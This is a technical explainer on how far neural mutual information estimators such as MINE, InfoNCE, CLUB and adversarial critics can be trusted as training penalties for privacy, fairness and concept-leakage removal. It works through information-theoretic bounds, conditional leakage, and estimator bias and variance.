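# How far neural mutual information estimators can be trusted as training penalties

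## What a mutual information penalty is and what its value means

A mutual information penalty is a term in a neural network's training loss that grows with the amount of information the network's internal representation contains about a chosen attribute. Developers use one when they want a model to work without that information. For example, they may want it to screen for depression from a person's voice without encoding gender, or to grade answers without regard to their length. The encoder is the part of the model that turns an input X into a representation Z. T is the attribute to remove, and Y is the label the model should predict.

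Nobody can compute the penalty exactly for most representations of this kind, so training relies on an estimate, usually from a second network g, called the critic. The estimate can fall because the information has left Z or because the critic no longer detects information that is still there, and the loss curve looks the same in both cases.

### Mutual information

The mutual information between Z and T is the amount by which knowing Z reduces uncertainty about T:

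I(Z;T) = H(T) − H(T|Z)

H(T) is the entropy of T, or the uncertainty about T before observing Z, and H(T|Z) is the average uncertainty left after observing Z. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one bit is ln 2, or 0.693, nats. A binary attribute that splits the population in half has an entropy of one bit, so no representation can carry more than 0.693 nats of information about it.

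*Mutual Information Neural Estimation* (Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues, 2018) uses an equivalent form, which compares the pairs of Z and T that really occur with pairs made by shuffling the T values to break any link. Mutual information is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, between the real pairs and the shuffled ones. It is zero exactly when Z and T are independent. Correlation, by contrast, can be zero even when two variables depend on each other in a curved or conditional way.

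Mutual information also obeys the data processing inequality, which means that processing Z cannot add information about T. If a later layer or an outsider's classifier computes W from Z alone, then I(W;T) is at most I(Z;T). If I(Z;T) is zero, an attacker who sees only Z can learn nothing about T, whatever their computing power. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, use this property to reduce bias in reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. They penalise information about length, sycophancy or formatting in the reward model's last hidden states. The score is computed from those states alone, so it cannot contain more of this information than they do.

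A one-to-one map leaves mutual information unchanged. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare show this by applying the data processing inequality once to the map and once to its inverse. An encoder therefore removes no information by rotating Z or scrambling it with a fixed key, even if a particular critic can no longer extract that information from the result.

### The objective and its uses

The training objective adds the information to whatever loss the model already has:

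loss = task loss + β × I(Z;T)

The penalty weight β sets how much task performance the developer will give up to remove each nat of mutual information. *Learning Unbiased Representations via Mutual Information Backpropagation* (2020) uses an objective of this form, which later work on privacy, fairness, leakage and disentanglement has adapted.

Speech is a natural privacy case because a voice reveals far more than the words. In *InfoShield*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a depression screener on recordings of 118 Italian speakers, with a penalty intended to hide gender and age. They then audited it with an attacker, a predictor of T trained after the encoder is frozen. The attacker predicted gender with 92.6% accuracy from the raw features and 55.5% from the penalised representation. The screener's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.784, compared with 0.834 for a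 model without the penalty.

However, their penalty measured information about the transcript rather than gender. Wu and colleagues justify the substitution with an inequality: I(Z;gender) is at most I(Z;transcript) plus the information that gender and transcript share once Z is known. The inequality is false. If every speaker reads the same sentence, both terms on the right are zero, but Z can still reveal gender through the pitch of the voice. The correct second term is the information that Z gives about gender among speakers with the same transcript, and only a general compression term in their loss acts on it. Any protection measured with the attacker is therefore an empirical result that the penalty does not guarantee.

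In fairness work, T is one or more protected attributes, and the penalty can apply to the model's predictions instead of a hidden layer. *MIFair*, by Monnier, George and colleagues, adds a weighted I(A;B) to the task loss, where A holds the sensitive attributes and B is a variable derived from the predictions. If B is simply the prediction, zero information means statistical parity, where every group receives each prediction at the same rate. In a test on predicting hair colour from celebrity photographs, the strongest setting cut the information by 96% and reduced accuracy by 9.1%.

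Leakage removal concerns concept bottleneck models, which pass each prediction through a layer of human-readable concepts so that a person can check the reasoning. The check fails if a concept score contains extra information about the answer. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines task leakage as the case where the predicted concept has more mutual information with the task label than the true concept has. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Moreau, Pineau Ferrand et al., 2026) adds the square of that difference, scaled by the label's entropy, to the training loss. This pushes the predicted concept's mutual information towards the true concept's value rather than zero, so a score that carries too little information is also penalised. A concept such as "stadium", for example, should carry some information about whether an article is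 sports news.

Disentanglement trains two learned representations to hold different information, so T is a vector rather than a label. *MuteSwap* (Liu, Fang and Lin, 2025) takes a silent video of one person speaking and generates the speech in another person's voice. Its loss combines reconstruction error, a term that matches faces to voices, and a weighted estimate of the mutual information between the face embedding and the lip-movement embedding. Both embeddings come from the same footage, and unless training separates them, the original speaker's identity can leak into the converted speech.

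### Why training needs a substitute for the true value

The definition requires the probability of each value of T at each point z, but a developer has only samples. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) gives this as the basic obstacle to estimating mutual information in practice. If Z takes only a handful of values, the developer can estimate the probabilities by counting, as Monnier and colleagues do with their discrete predictions and groups. Moreau and colleagues smooth the samples into a density curve, which is feasible because each concept score is a single number. Neither method works for a hidden layer with 64 or 4,000 continuous dimensions. No two inputs land on the same z, so any estimate of T's probability there has to generalise from other points and is only as good as the model used to generalise. The distribution of Z also changes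 at every training step, because the encoder changes.

One solution is to assume a shape for the distribution. In *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to separate a language model's judgement of quality from its bias toward machine-translated text. They treat the two representations as jointly Gaussian, in which case covariance captures weak dependence, and they penalise the covariance. This relies entirely on the Gaussian assumption. If one coordinate is standard normal and another is its square, for example, their covariance is zero although the first determines the second.

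When T is a rich vector, the number of samples also limits how much information can be certified. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove that no method valid for every distribution can use N samples to certify, with high confidence, more than about 2 ln N + 5 nats. A binary T carries at most 0.693 nats, well below that limit, and its difficulties arise when the information is close to zero.

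Most penalties therefore use one of three substitutes:

- Lower-bound estimators such as MINE, the method of Belghazi and colleagues, train a critic to tell real pairs from shuffled ones and convert its output, by the Donsker–Varadhan formula, into a number that in theory never exceeds the true information.
- Upper-bound estimators, of which CLUB is the best known, aim for a number that never falls below the true information.
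- An adversary is a critic that predicts T from Z while the encoder trains to make it fail, and the penalty treats its failure as a sign that the information has gone.

An adversary trained to predict T from Z also gives a lower bound on I(Z;T). H(T|Z) is the smallest expected log loss that any predictor of T from Z can reach, an identity that *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning* (2020) uses to describe a worst-case adversary. A real adversary's expected log loss is at least H(T|Z), so subtracting it from H(T) gives at most I(Z;T).

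Someone who wants to increase mutual information can safely maximise a lower bound, because the true value has to stay above it. But minimising a lower bound does not force the true value down. Suppose the critic's estimate starts at 0.28 nats, with the truth at 0.30, and training brings the estimate to 0.01. For a balanced binary T, the truth may now be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.693 nats. *Bottlenecks CLUB* (2022) warns that minimising its own lower bound on leakage may not minimise the largest leakage possible.

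*CutClean* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which the encoder trains to maximise the adversary's loss and the adversary ends up confidently wrong. Suppose the adversary gives the wrong answer 99% of the time, each time with 99% confidence. It can be wrong this consistently only if the encoder represents the attribute reliably. Reversing its answers would make them right 99% of the time, so Z must hold at least 0.64 nats about T. Yet H(T) minus the adversary's loss is about −3.9 nats, which would suggest that the encoder had removed the attribute very successfully.

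The standard remedy is to keep refitting the critic so that the lower bound stays close to the true mutual information as the encoder changes. *Learning Unbiased Representations* does this with an inner maximisation over the critic inside an outer minimisation over the encoder. An upper bound would in principle be better, because lowering it forces the true value down. But CLUB, which is designed as an upper bound, also requires fitting a network, and Li and colleagues update theirs in every batch to keep the estimate accurate.

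### From nats to an attacker's accuracy

To interpret a penalty of 0.01 nats, we have to translate it into what someone could do with Z. Let T be binary and balanced, so blind guessing is right half the time, and let an attacker guess T from Z with accuracy a. Let h(a) = −a ln a − (1−a) ln(1−a) be the binary entropy, which measures the uncertainty about whether a given guess is right.

The attacker computes the guess from Z, so by the data processing inequality the guess leaves at least as much uncertainty about T as Z does. Someone who knows the guess needs only one further fact to recover T, namely whether the guess was right, and the uncertainty about that fact is at most h(a). Hence H(T|Z) ≤ h(a), and since H(T) = ln 2,

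I(Z;T) ≥ ln 2 − h(a)

This is Fano's inequality for two classes. *Quantum information theory* proves the general version, which has an extra term for attributes with more than two values. The simpler form in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (2019) is no use here because, with two classes, its lower bound on the error rate is never positive.

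At an accuracy of 56%, h(a) is 0.6859 and ln 2 is 0.6931, so Z carries at least the difference, 0.0072 nats. A penalty value of 0.002 is therefore too low if an attacker's true accuracy is 56%.

To go from a known amount of information to a limit on every attacker, compare the distribution of Z in the two groups. Their statistical distance D is the largest difference in probability that any yes-or-no test of Z shows between them. An attacker is such a test, and its accuracy is one half plus half the difference it achieves, so no attacker does better than 1/2 + D/2. Next, mix the two groups in equal parts. I(Z;T) is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of each group from the mixture, and each group lies at statistical distance D/2 from it. Pinsker's inequality puts the divergence at no less than twice the square of the distance, which here is D²/2. So I(Z;T) ≥ D²/2, and

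D ≤ √(2 I(Z;T)), with accuracy at most 1/2 + √(I(Z;T)/2)

With 0.01 nats, D is at most 0.141 and no attacker can exceed about 57.1%.

Both results limit accuracy for a given amount of information, but a low accuracy doesn't guarantee that the information is small, even if the attacker is the best possible. For example, if Z reveals T for 12% of people and is blank for everyone else, the best attacker is right 56% of the time, yet Z carries 0.12 × ln 2, or 0.083 nats, more than ten times the minimum for that accuracy. This example is the worst case, since the information is at most (2a − 1) ln 2 when the best attacker's accuracy is a.

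| Accuracy of the best possible attacker | Least information (nats) | Most information (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.0002 | 0.014 |
| 52% | 0.0008 | 0.028 |
| 55% | 0.0050 | 0.069 |
| 56% | 0.0072 | 0.083 |
| 60% | 0.020 | 0.139 |
| 70% | 0.082 | 0.277 |
| 90% | 0.368 | 0.555 |

For privacy, it matters how the leaked information is spread across the population. A true mutual information of 0.01 nats could mean either a slight leak about everyone or full exposure of 1.4% of people.

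These figures assume that T is balanced. If 70% of people share one value, an attacker who always guesses that value scores 70% with no information, so *CutClean* takes the share of the largest class as the accuracy to expect when the information reaches zero. The figures also assume that accuracy is measured over the whole population. In the speech study, the 55.5% is an average over five test folds of about 24 speakers each, with a spread of 16.9 points. For a balanced attribute, an accuracy of 55.5% would imply at least 0.006 nats, while 72.4%, which is one spread higher, would imply at least 0.10 nats, so the measurement barely constrains how much information remains.

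When the mutual information is near zero, an attacker's maximum accuracy above chance grows with its square root, so even very small leaks matter. A leak of 0.001 nats allows up to 52.2% accuracy, and 0.005 nats allows up to 55%. The same amounts matter much less at higher accuracies. For an attacker at 90%, another 0.005 nats raises the ceiling by only about a quarter of a percentage point. An estimator with an error of 0.01 nats would be excellent for most purposes, but it cannot distinguish a representation that reveals nothing from one that lets an attacker reach 57%.

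Penalties often operate in this range. In one comparison on census data, Monnier and colleagues trained a model with no penalty, and the mutual information between its predictions and the sensitive attributes was only 0.0283. A strong penalty reduced it to 0.0045. A developer who wants to hold every attacker to 52% accuracy on a balanced attribute has to get the true value below 0.0008 nats. A limit of 55% still requires a value below 0.005 nats, so the penalty has to be accurate to thousandths of a nat near zero.

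## Deciding what has to be removed

Driving I(Z;T) to zero makes Z independent of T across the whole population. This removes too much for some purposes and too little for others, and a better estimator doesn't help if the target is wrong. Before training anything, a developer can use the labels alone to work out much of what should be removed.

### Independence overall or given the task label

Suppose a hospital shares representations of chest X-rays so that others can detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. It wants to hide whether the patient has a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. Chest tubes are a common treatment for collapsed lungs, so anyone who learns the diagnosis can make a good guess about the tube without the image. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, call this imputation: Y alone reveals something about T. What the representation adds is conditional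 leakage, the information Z gives about T among cases with the same Y. The chain rule for mutual information separates the two:

I(Z,Y;T) = I(Y;T) + I(Z;T|Y)

The left side is everything someone can learn about T from Z and the label together. The first term on the right is imputation, a property of the data that no encoder can change. *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (Stadler, Kulynych et al., 2024) calls it the fundamental leakage of the task, because a service that reports Y cannot conceal it. The second term is conditional leakage.

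A representation Z can have zero overall information about an attribute T and still have maximal conditional leakage given Y. In an example from He and colleagues, Y and T are independent fair coin flips and Z is their exclusive or (XOR), so Z is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Z alone doesn't help in guessing T, so I(Z;T) is zero, and even a perfect estimator of it would return zero. But someone who also knows Y can recover T every time, so I(Z;T|Y) is 0.693 nats, the most a binary attribute allows. Conversely, if Z is a copy of Y, the conditional leakage is zero while I(Z;T) equals I(Y;T), which is positive whenever Y and T are dependent.

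Imputation can also make an attack look more successful than it is. *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2022) compared attacks on trained models with imputation, meaning guesses based only on correlations in the data. On two datasets, the black-box attacks posed no significant risk beyond imputation.

The right target depends on the purpose. Statistical parity is an overall target, while equalised odds, which requires the same true and false positive rates in each group, is a conditional one. For privacy, a recipient who is entitled to know Y can also estimate T from it, so the hospital can only control the conditional term. An estimator of I(Z;T) can usually be adapted to measure the conditional term by shuffling T only among cases with the same label and averaging over labels, though this leaves less data for each comparison.

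### Why one representation cannot meet both targets

If Y and T are associated, a useful representation cannot be both independent of T overall and independent of T given Y. A proof by He and colleagues covers the case where Y and T are binary and all four combinations of their values occur. Let p₁ and p₀ be the shares of positive labels among people with T = 1 and T = 0, and let Δ = p₁ − p₀ measure the association.

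If a score computed from Z has average g₁ for positive cases and g₀ for negative cases in both groups, its average in group t is g₀ + pₜ(g₁ − g₀). The two groups' averages then differ by Δ(g₁ − g₀), which must be zero for overall independence. If Δ is not zero, g₁ must equal g₀, so the score's average is the same for positive and negative cases. The same argument applies to every bounded function of Z, so in that case a Z that meets both targets carries no information about Y.

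The result also has a linear version. A representation Z is linearly guarded when no linear predictor of T from Z does better than a constant guess, which is true exactly when the two groups have the same average representation. If Δ is not zero, a representation that is linearly guarded both overall and within each label must have the same average for positive and negative cases. This result does not determine what a nonlinear classifier could recover about T or Y.

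### What overall audits miss

To measure the two kinds of leakage, He and colleagues use the AUROC, the probability that an attacker's score ranks a random person with T = 1 above a random person with T = 0. Chance is 0.5. Someone who ranks people by Y alone reaches

imputation ceiling = 1/2 + |Δ|/2

If Z adds nothing about T beyond Y, no attacker can exceed this ceiling. A higher score therefore proves conditional leakage, but a lower one doesn't rule it out. The conditional AUROC avoids this problem by comparing only people with the same label, then averaging over labels, with each label weighted by its number of pairs. If Z and T are independent given Y, the conditional AUROC is 0.5, but a measured 0.5 could also come from a weak attacker or from an average that hides leakage under one of the labels.

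Their main case uses 19,237 radiographs from a hospital in New Zealand. Of these, 3,196 show a pneumothorax, 1,423 show a chest tube, and 1,253 show both. The association Δ is about 0.77 and the imputation ceiling is 0.886. They applied LEACE, which removes the overall linear association between finished representations and T, and their own variant, which removes it within each diagnosis.

| AUROC | No erasure | LEACE | Erasure within each diagnosis |
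|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker on tube, all patients | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Attacker on tube, same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Linear classifier for pneumothorax | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Neural classifier for pneumothorax | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

After LEACE, the representations passed two common audits but still revealed information beyond the diagnosis. A linear classifier for the tube scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit LEACE, but LEACE guarantees that result. The attacker's overall score of 0.804 was below the imputation ceiling, which seemed to indicate that the representations revealed only the diagnosis. Among patients with the same diagnosis, however, the attacker reached 0.771, far above the 0.578 set as the upper limit of noise.

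The overall score did not show this because about 80% of the pairs it compares have different diagnoses. LEACE made the attacker worse at ranking those pairs, which pulled the average below the ceiling even though the attacker still did well on pairs with the same diagnosis. Using the overall score to choose an eraser would also lead to the wrong choice. The within-diagnosis version looks leakier, at 0.857 against 0.804 for LEACE, but the two leak about the same amount beyond the diagnosis, and LEACE does much more damage to the linear classifier.

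This result comes from one pair of attributes at one hospital, and each test fold had only 34 images with a tube but no pneumothorax. He and colleagues tested 85 pairs of attributes in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, with four image encoders. The association between the paired attributes ranged from zero to 0.684, the value for smiling and high cheekbones. After LEACE, the conditional AUROC averaged 0.860 to 0.900, depending on the encoder, and 91.5% to 97.3% of the original conditional leakage remained.

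However, the results of an overall attack on the photographs differed from those of the conditional attack by only about 0.003 on average, and by 0.008 to 0.010 in the third of pairs with the strongest association between T and Y. Erasing within labels reduced the damage to linear classifiers in that third, but the improvement across all 85 pairs was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The choice between overall and conditional removal therefore matters mainly when T and Y are strongly associated, which a developer can check by counting labels.

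### Average or worst-case exposure

Mutual information is an average, so it can be very low even when a few people are fully exposed. If Z reveals a balanced T for 1% of people and nothing about T for everyone else, I(Z;T) is only 0.0069 nats and the best attacker is right 50.5% of the time. If the same 0.0069 nats were spread evenly, so that every guess was equally reliable, the attacker would be right 55.9% of the time. The first representation therefore looks safer by accuracy, even though it completely exposes some people. An accuracy test on 1,000 people would probably miss them, because the ten exposed people add about five correct guesses, while chance typically moves the total by about 16.

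Mutual information also understates leaks about rare attributes. If 1% of people have a condition, its entropy is 0.056 nats, so a representation that identifies all of them has a penalty of only 0.056. Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2019), in *Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation*, instead measure the largest gap any attacker can achieve between the groups in how often it answers "yes". This is the statistical distance D, which is 1 whenever Z reveals T completely, however rare T is. But D still averages over the people in each group, so it is only 0.01 in the example with 1% exposed.

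A worst-case guarantee limits what each individual output can reveal. Under local differential privacy, any two inputs must produce a given z with probabilities that differ by at most a factor of e^ε. With ε = 0.2 and a balanced T, no output can make an attacker more than 55% sure of anyone's attribute. *Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (2022) shows that if the leakage at every output is at most ε, mutual information is also at most ε, but that a small mutual information does not limit the leakage at individual outputs in this way.

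Protecting against the worst case takes more noise and can lose more accuracy. *Breaking the Gaussian Barrier* (Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2025) notes that the noise needed for differential privacy grows with the square root of the number of dimensions released, while methods that bound mutual information often need an amount that doesn't depend on dimension. In experiments on census records and face photographs, Zhao and colleagues found that differentially private methods could lose far more task accuracy than adversarial training. An average measure such as mutual information may be enough when the aim is to reduce a model's average reliance on an attribute, but a low value isn't enough when exposing one patient would be a serious harm.

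### Which readers the protection must stop

Mutual information counts everything that any reader could extract, with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a version for a limited family of predictors V:

I_V(Z→T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T|Z)

The first term is the lowest expected log loss that a predictor in V can reach without Z, and the second is the lowest it can reach with Z. If V contains every possible predictor, the result is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only language models and Z is an encrypted message, the usable information is close to zero even though the mutual information is high.

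The restriction makes estimation easier. For families of limited complexity, Xu and colleagues prove that the error typically shrinks as the inverse square root of the number of samples. But the data processing inequality no longer holds, because processing can create usable information, as when a message is decrypted. A representation that is safe from linear predictors may therefore become unsafe if someone adds a nonlinear layer.

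This applies to every neural penalty, because a critic can detect only what its architecture can express. A developer who writes I(Z;T) in the objective in practice penalises the information that critic can use. That can be enough if only a fixed linear layer inside the same model uses Z, but not if other people receive Z and can train any model on it. In the CelebA experiment by He and colleagues, linear attackers scored 0.538 to 0.554 on new photographs after LEACE, while small neural networks scored 0.863 to 0.903.

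Using a richer family of readers helps only up to a point. Some methods map Z into a larger space of nonlinear features and remove the linear traces of T there. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) point out that this stops only readers that are linear in those features. Their own method targets every reader by minimising a measure of dependence that in theory is zero only under full independence. But a sufficiently complex function can find an apparent link in any finite sample, so to estimate this measure they still need an assumption about which patterns matter, namely that any dependence is reasonably smooth.

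### The cost of removal when T and Y are correlated

If a classifier's predictions are independent of T, it must make errors whenever the groups have different rates of Y. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove that

error in group 0 + error in group 1 ≥ |Δ|

If predictions are independent of the group, the classifier must predict "positive" at the same rate r in both groups. In a group whose true rate is pₜ, at least a fraction |pₜ − r| of the predictions must be wrong, so the two groups' error rates add up to at least |p₁ − p₀|.

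In the radiograph data, the two error rates must therefore add up to at least 77%, so at least one group has an error rate of 39% or more. The overall error can still be low, because only 7.4% of the images show a tube. A classifier that is wrong on 77% of those images and right on all the others has an overall error of 5.7%.

Partial removal loosens the limit but does not eliminate it. Zhao and colleagues prove a trade-off between the errors and the attacker's advantage D, but their bound is loose. When T and Y are identical and D is zero, it only requires the errors to sum to at least 0.5, although the true minimum is 1. Adapting Zhao and Gordon's argument gives a stronger bound, because the prediction rates can now differ by at most D and the errors must therefore sum to at least |Δ| − D. In the radiograph case, the errors still sum to at least 67% when D is held to 0.10.

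Zhao and colleagues also give a privacy guarantee based on H(T|Z), which sets a minimum error rate for any attacker. This bound is also loose. When a balanced attribute is completely removed, every attacker would be wrong half the time, but the bound guarantees an error rate of only 19%. In their experiments, they replaced H(T|Z) with the loss of the best adversary they trained, so a weak adversary makes the guarantee look stronger than it is.

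A developer may not have a particular task in mind and may simply want to keep as much of the input as possible. Basu Roy Chowdhury, Dubey and colleagues study this case in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025). They assume that there are finitely many possible inputs and that each belongs to only one group. If I(Z;T) = 0, then

I(Z;X) ≤ H(X|T)

so Z can keep at most the variation that exists within groups. Take four equally likely inputs, with x₁ and x₂ in one group and x₃ and x₄ in the other. Mapping x₁ and x₃ to one value, and x₂ and x₄ to another, reaches the limit. Z then holds 0.693 of the original 1.386 nats and none about T. This works because the two groups' probabilities match up. If one group were split 50–50 and the other 90–10, the only mapping without randomness that achieves perfect erasure would send every input to the same value. Z could then keep information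 about X only if the mapping involved some randomness.

Reaching this limit doesn't make Z useful for a particular task. If x₁ and x₄ are the positive cases, the mapping above is the XOR example. Z satisfies I(Z;T) = 0 and keeps as much of X as possible, but it carries no information about Y and reveals T to anyone who knows Y.

All of these results concern hiding one named attribute. Hiding every attribute is harder. Stadler and colleagues prove that if every label has some chance of being correct for every input, a representation that is informative about Y always reveals some attribute beyond what Y reveals. In their experiments on face photographs, training the model to hide the attribute that leaked most reduced that leak, but they always found another attribute that an attacker could infer.

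### How an unattainable target distorts training

The same trade-off exists in nats, where it can be compared directly with the training loss. Expanding I(Z,Y;T) in the other order gives I(Z;T) + I(Y;T|Z). Setting this equal to the first expansion, and using the fact that I(Y;T|Z) is at most H(Y|Z), gives

I(Z;T) ≥ I(Y;T) − H(Y|Z)

In the radiograph data, I(Y;T), calculated from the label counts, is about 0.10 nats. A representation Z that determines the diagnosis must therefore carry at least that much information about the tube. If Z carries less, then H(Y|Z), the lowest cross-entropy loss that any classifier can reach on the task from Z, is at least as large as the shortfall.

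Suppose the task loss is cross-entropy and the image determines the diagnosis Y. With an exact penalty and a weight β below 1, the best representation is a copy of Y, which leaves all 0.10 nats in place. If β is above about 4.3 in this example, task performance collapses because a representation that contains no information has a lower total loss than a perfect copy of Y.

With an estimated penalty, the encoder can bring both the task loss and the penalty close to zero by keeping the diagnosis in a form that the critic cannot detect. No representation could do this under an exact penalty. Training favours any change that hides the diagnosis from the critic in this way, because it lowers the total loss, and the stronger the association between T and Y, the more the loss can fall.

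A conditional target removes this conflict because it no longer requires the encoder to remove information that the task needs. A copy of Y has no conditional leakage, so if the input determines the label, the encoder can reduce the leakage to zero without losing task performance. If the labels are noisy, the encoder can only predict Y, and its errors may still depend on T. A weak critic can also miss conditional leakage.

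The inequality also provides a check on an overall penalty. A classifier's expected loss is at least H(Y|Z), so I(Z;T) is at least I(Y;T) minus that loss. If I(Y;T) is 0.10 nats and the task loss on held-out data is 0.04, then Z carries at least 0.06 nats about T, apart from sampling error, and a penalty value of 0.01 must be too low. The check is valid only if the loss is unweighted and uses natural logarithms, and it can detect a problem only when the loss is below I(Y;T).

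## Lower-bound estimators: MINE and its relatives

After choosing a target, a developer must estimate it at every training step. MINE is the best-known estimator that approaches I(Z;T) from below. NWJ, InfoNCE and SMILE change parts of its formula to reduce bias or noise.

### The Donsker–Varadhan bound

Let P be the distribution of real pairs (z, t), and let Q be the distribution of pairs after shuffling T. The density ratio

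r(z,t) = P(z,t) / Q(z,t)

measures how much more common a pair is in the data than it would be if Z and T were independent. I(Z;T) is the average of ln r over real pairs. For a binary T, r equals p(t|z)/p(t). If T is balanced and a given z makes t = 1 56% likely, r is 1.12 for that z with t = 1 and 0.88 with t = 0.

Nobody knows r, but a critic g that gives each pair a score implies a guess at it. Multiply the probability of every shuffled pair by e^g, then divide by the average of e^g so that the probabilities still add up to one:

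G(z,t) = Q(z,t) × e^g(z,t) / E_Q[e^g]

G/Q is the critic's guess at r. The average of its logarithm over real pairs is the Donsker–Varadhan value:

DV(g) = E_P[g] − ln E_Q[e^g]

To find the error, Belghazi and colleagues subtract this from the true information, the average of ln(P/Q) over real pairs. The Q terms cancel, which leaves

I(Z;T) − DV(g) = E_P[ln(P/G)] = KL(P‖G)

A Kullback–Leibler divergence is never negative, so DV(g) cannot exceed the true mutual information for any critic g. DV(g) equals the true mutual information when G equals P, which happens when g is ln r plus any constant.

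MINE uses a neural network for g and trains it to maximise DV(g). At each step it takes a batch of real pairs, shuffles the values of T within the batch, computes the two averages and updates g's weights to raise DV(g). When DV(g) is used as a penalty, training also updates the encoder's weights to lower it.

### Bias from minibatches

The bound holds for averages over the whole distributions, but MINE takes the logarithm of a batch average. Because the logarithm is concave, the logarithm of a noisy average is too low on average. MINE subtracts this term, so its estimate of the bound is too high on average. For a fixed critic g and n shuffled pairs, the excess is about V/(2n), where V is the variance of e^g over shuffled pairs, scaled so that e^g averages one. Poole and colleagues conclude that MINE's sampled value is neither a lower nor an upper bound on the mutual information.

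The gradients have a related bias. The gradient of ln E_Q[e^g] is a weighted average of the gradients at the shuffled pairs, with weights proportional to e^g. Suppose one shuffled pair in 1,000 has e^g = 1,000 and all the others have e^g = 1. Over the whole distribution, the rare pairs have about half the weight. But about 90% of batches of 100 pairs contain none of them, and in the rest their share of the weight can't exceed 100%. Their average share across batches is therefore only about 9%.

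Belghazi and colleagues reduce this bias by dividing by a moving average of e^g over many batches. In the example, the moving average settles near 2. A rare pair then has a weight of 5 in the one batch in ten that contains it, which averages to the correct value of one half across batches. However, this method adds noise, because the total weight in that batch is about eleven times the usual amount.

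Poole and colleagues show that this correction has a sound basis. For any positive number a, ln x is at most x/a + ln a − 1, so

E_P[g] − E_Q[e^g]/a − ln a + 1

is also a lower bound on the information. For a fixed a, a batch estimates it without bias, because the formula takes no logarithm of a batch average. If a is the moving average, its gradient is exactly MINE's corrected gradient. MINE still reports DV(g), however, so the correction improves training without turning the reported number into a bound. A developer who wants a bound can report this formula instead.

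### NWJ, InfoNCE and SMILE

NWJ, which takes its name from Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan, sets a to the constant e:

NWJ(g) = E_P[g] − E_Q[e^(g−1)]

NWJ's sampled values and gradients are unbiased, but for any given critic NWJ(g) is never above DV(g) and usually below it. The overall level of the critic's scores also matters, because only g = 1 + ln r is optimal. If an otherwise perfect critic scores every pair 0.1 too high, DV(g) does not change but NWJ(g) falls by 0.005 nats, which is most of the 0.0072 nats implied by an attacker's 56% accuracy.

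InfoNCE comes from *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018). It measures how well the critic picks out the real partner of each z from the n values of T in the batch:

InfoNCE(g) = average over i of ln [ e^g(zᵢ,tᵢ) / ( (1/n) Σⱼ e^g(zᵢ,tⱼ) ) ]

The original derivation used an approximation, and Poole and colleagues gave the first proof that InfoNCE is a lower bound on average. It is much less noisy than NWJ, but its estimate can never exceed ln n, because the sum in the denominator includes the real pair, which limits the fraction to n. With a batch of 128, this ceiling is 4.85 nats. Poole and colleagues also define a family of bounds between InfoNCE and NWJ, with a setting α that raises the ceiling to ln(n/α) but adds noise.

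InfoNCE underestimates mutual information even when the true value is below the estimator's ceiling. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues, 2025) shows that InfoNCE is a lower bound on a different divergence, which is smaller than the mutual information for any finite batch. The paper also gives a formula for the minimum shortfall, ln(1 + (e^I − 1)/n), but the formula is wrong. If Z fully reveals a balanced binary T and n is 2, it gives a minimum of 0.405 nats, while direct calculation gives a shortfall of 0.347 nats.

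An upper limit on InfoNCE's shortfall is more useful here. With the best critic, the shortfall is the average logarithm of the mean ratio r in the batch. By Jensen's inequality, this average is at most ln(1 + V/n), where V is now the variance of r over shuffled pairs. V is at most 1 for a binary T, so with a batch of 128, InfoNCE underestimates the information by at most 0.0078 nats, and by only about 0.0001 when the true information is 0.0072.

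SMILE, from Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, limits the influence of extreme scores on the shuffled average:

SMILE(g) = E_P[g] − ln E_Q[clip(e^g, e^−τ, e^τ)]

Here clip replaces values below e^−τ or above e^τ with those limits. A smaller τ reduces noise, but with clipping the estimate is no longer a lower bound. For example, if T has about 22,000 equally likely values and Z determines its value, the true information is 10 nats. With a perfect critic and τ = 5, SMILE gives 14.3 nats, because clipping shrinks the rare large values that should make up the shuffled average. When T is binary and balanced and Z carries little information about it, r stays close to 1, so clipping has no effect on a good critic and SMILE gives the same value as MINE.

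Ryu and colleagues list MINE and SMILE among the methods that train the critic on one objective and report another. In their experiments, Song and Ermon train SMILE's critic to classify pairs as real or shuffled, then put its scores into the clipped formula. The critic's training loss can therefore improve while the reported mutual information estimate falls, so a developer needs to log both to notice.

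### Noise with a perfect critic

Even a critic that has learned r exactly gives a noisy estimate, because it still has to average r over a finite number of shuffled pairs. The true average is always 1. The variance of r over shuffled pairs is E_Q[r²] − 1. Weighting shuffled pairs by r turns them into real pairs, so this equals E_P[r] − 1. By Jensen's inequality, E_P[r] is at least e raised to the average of ln r over real pairs, and that average is the mutual information. Song and Ermon therefore obtain

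variance of the estimate ≥ (e^I − 1)/n

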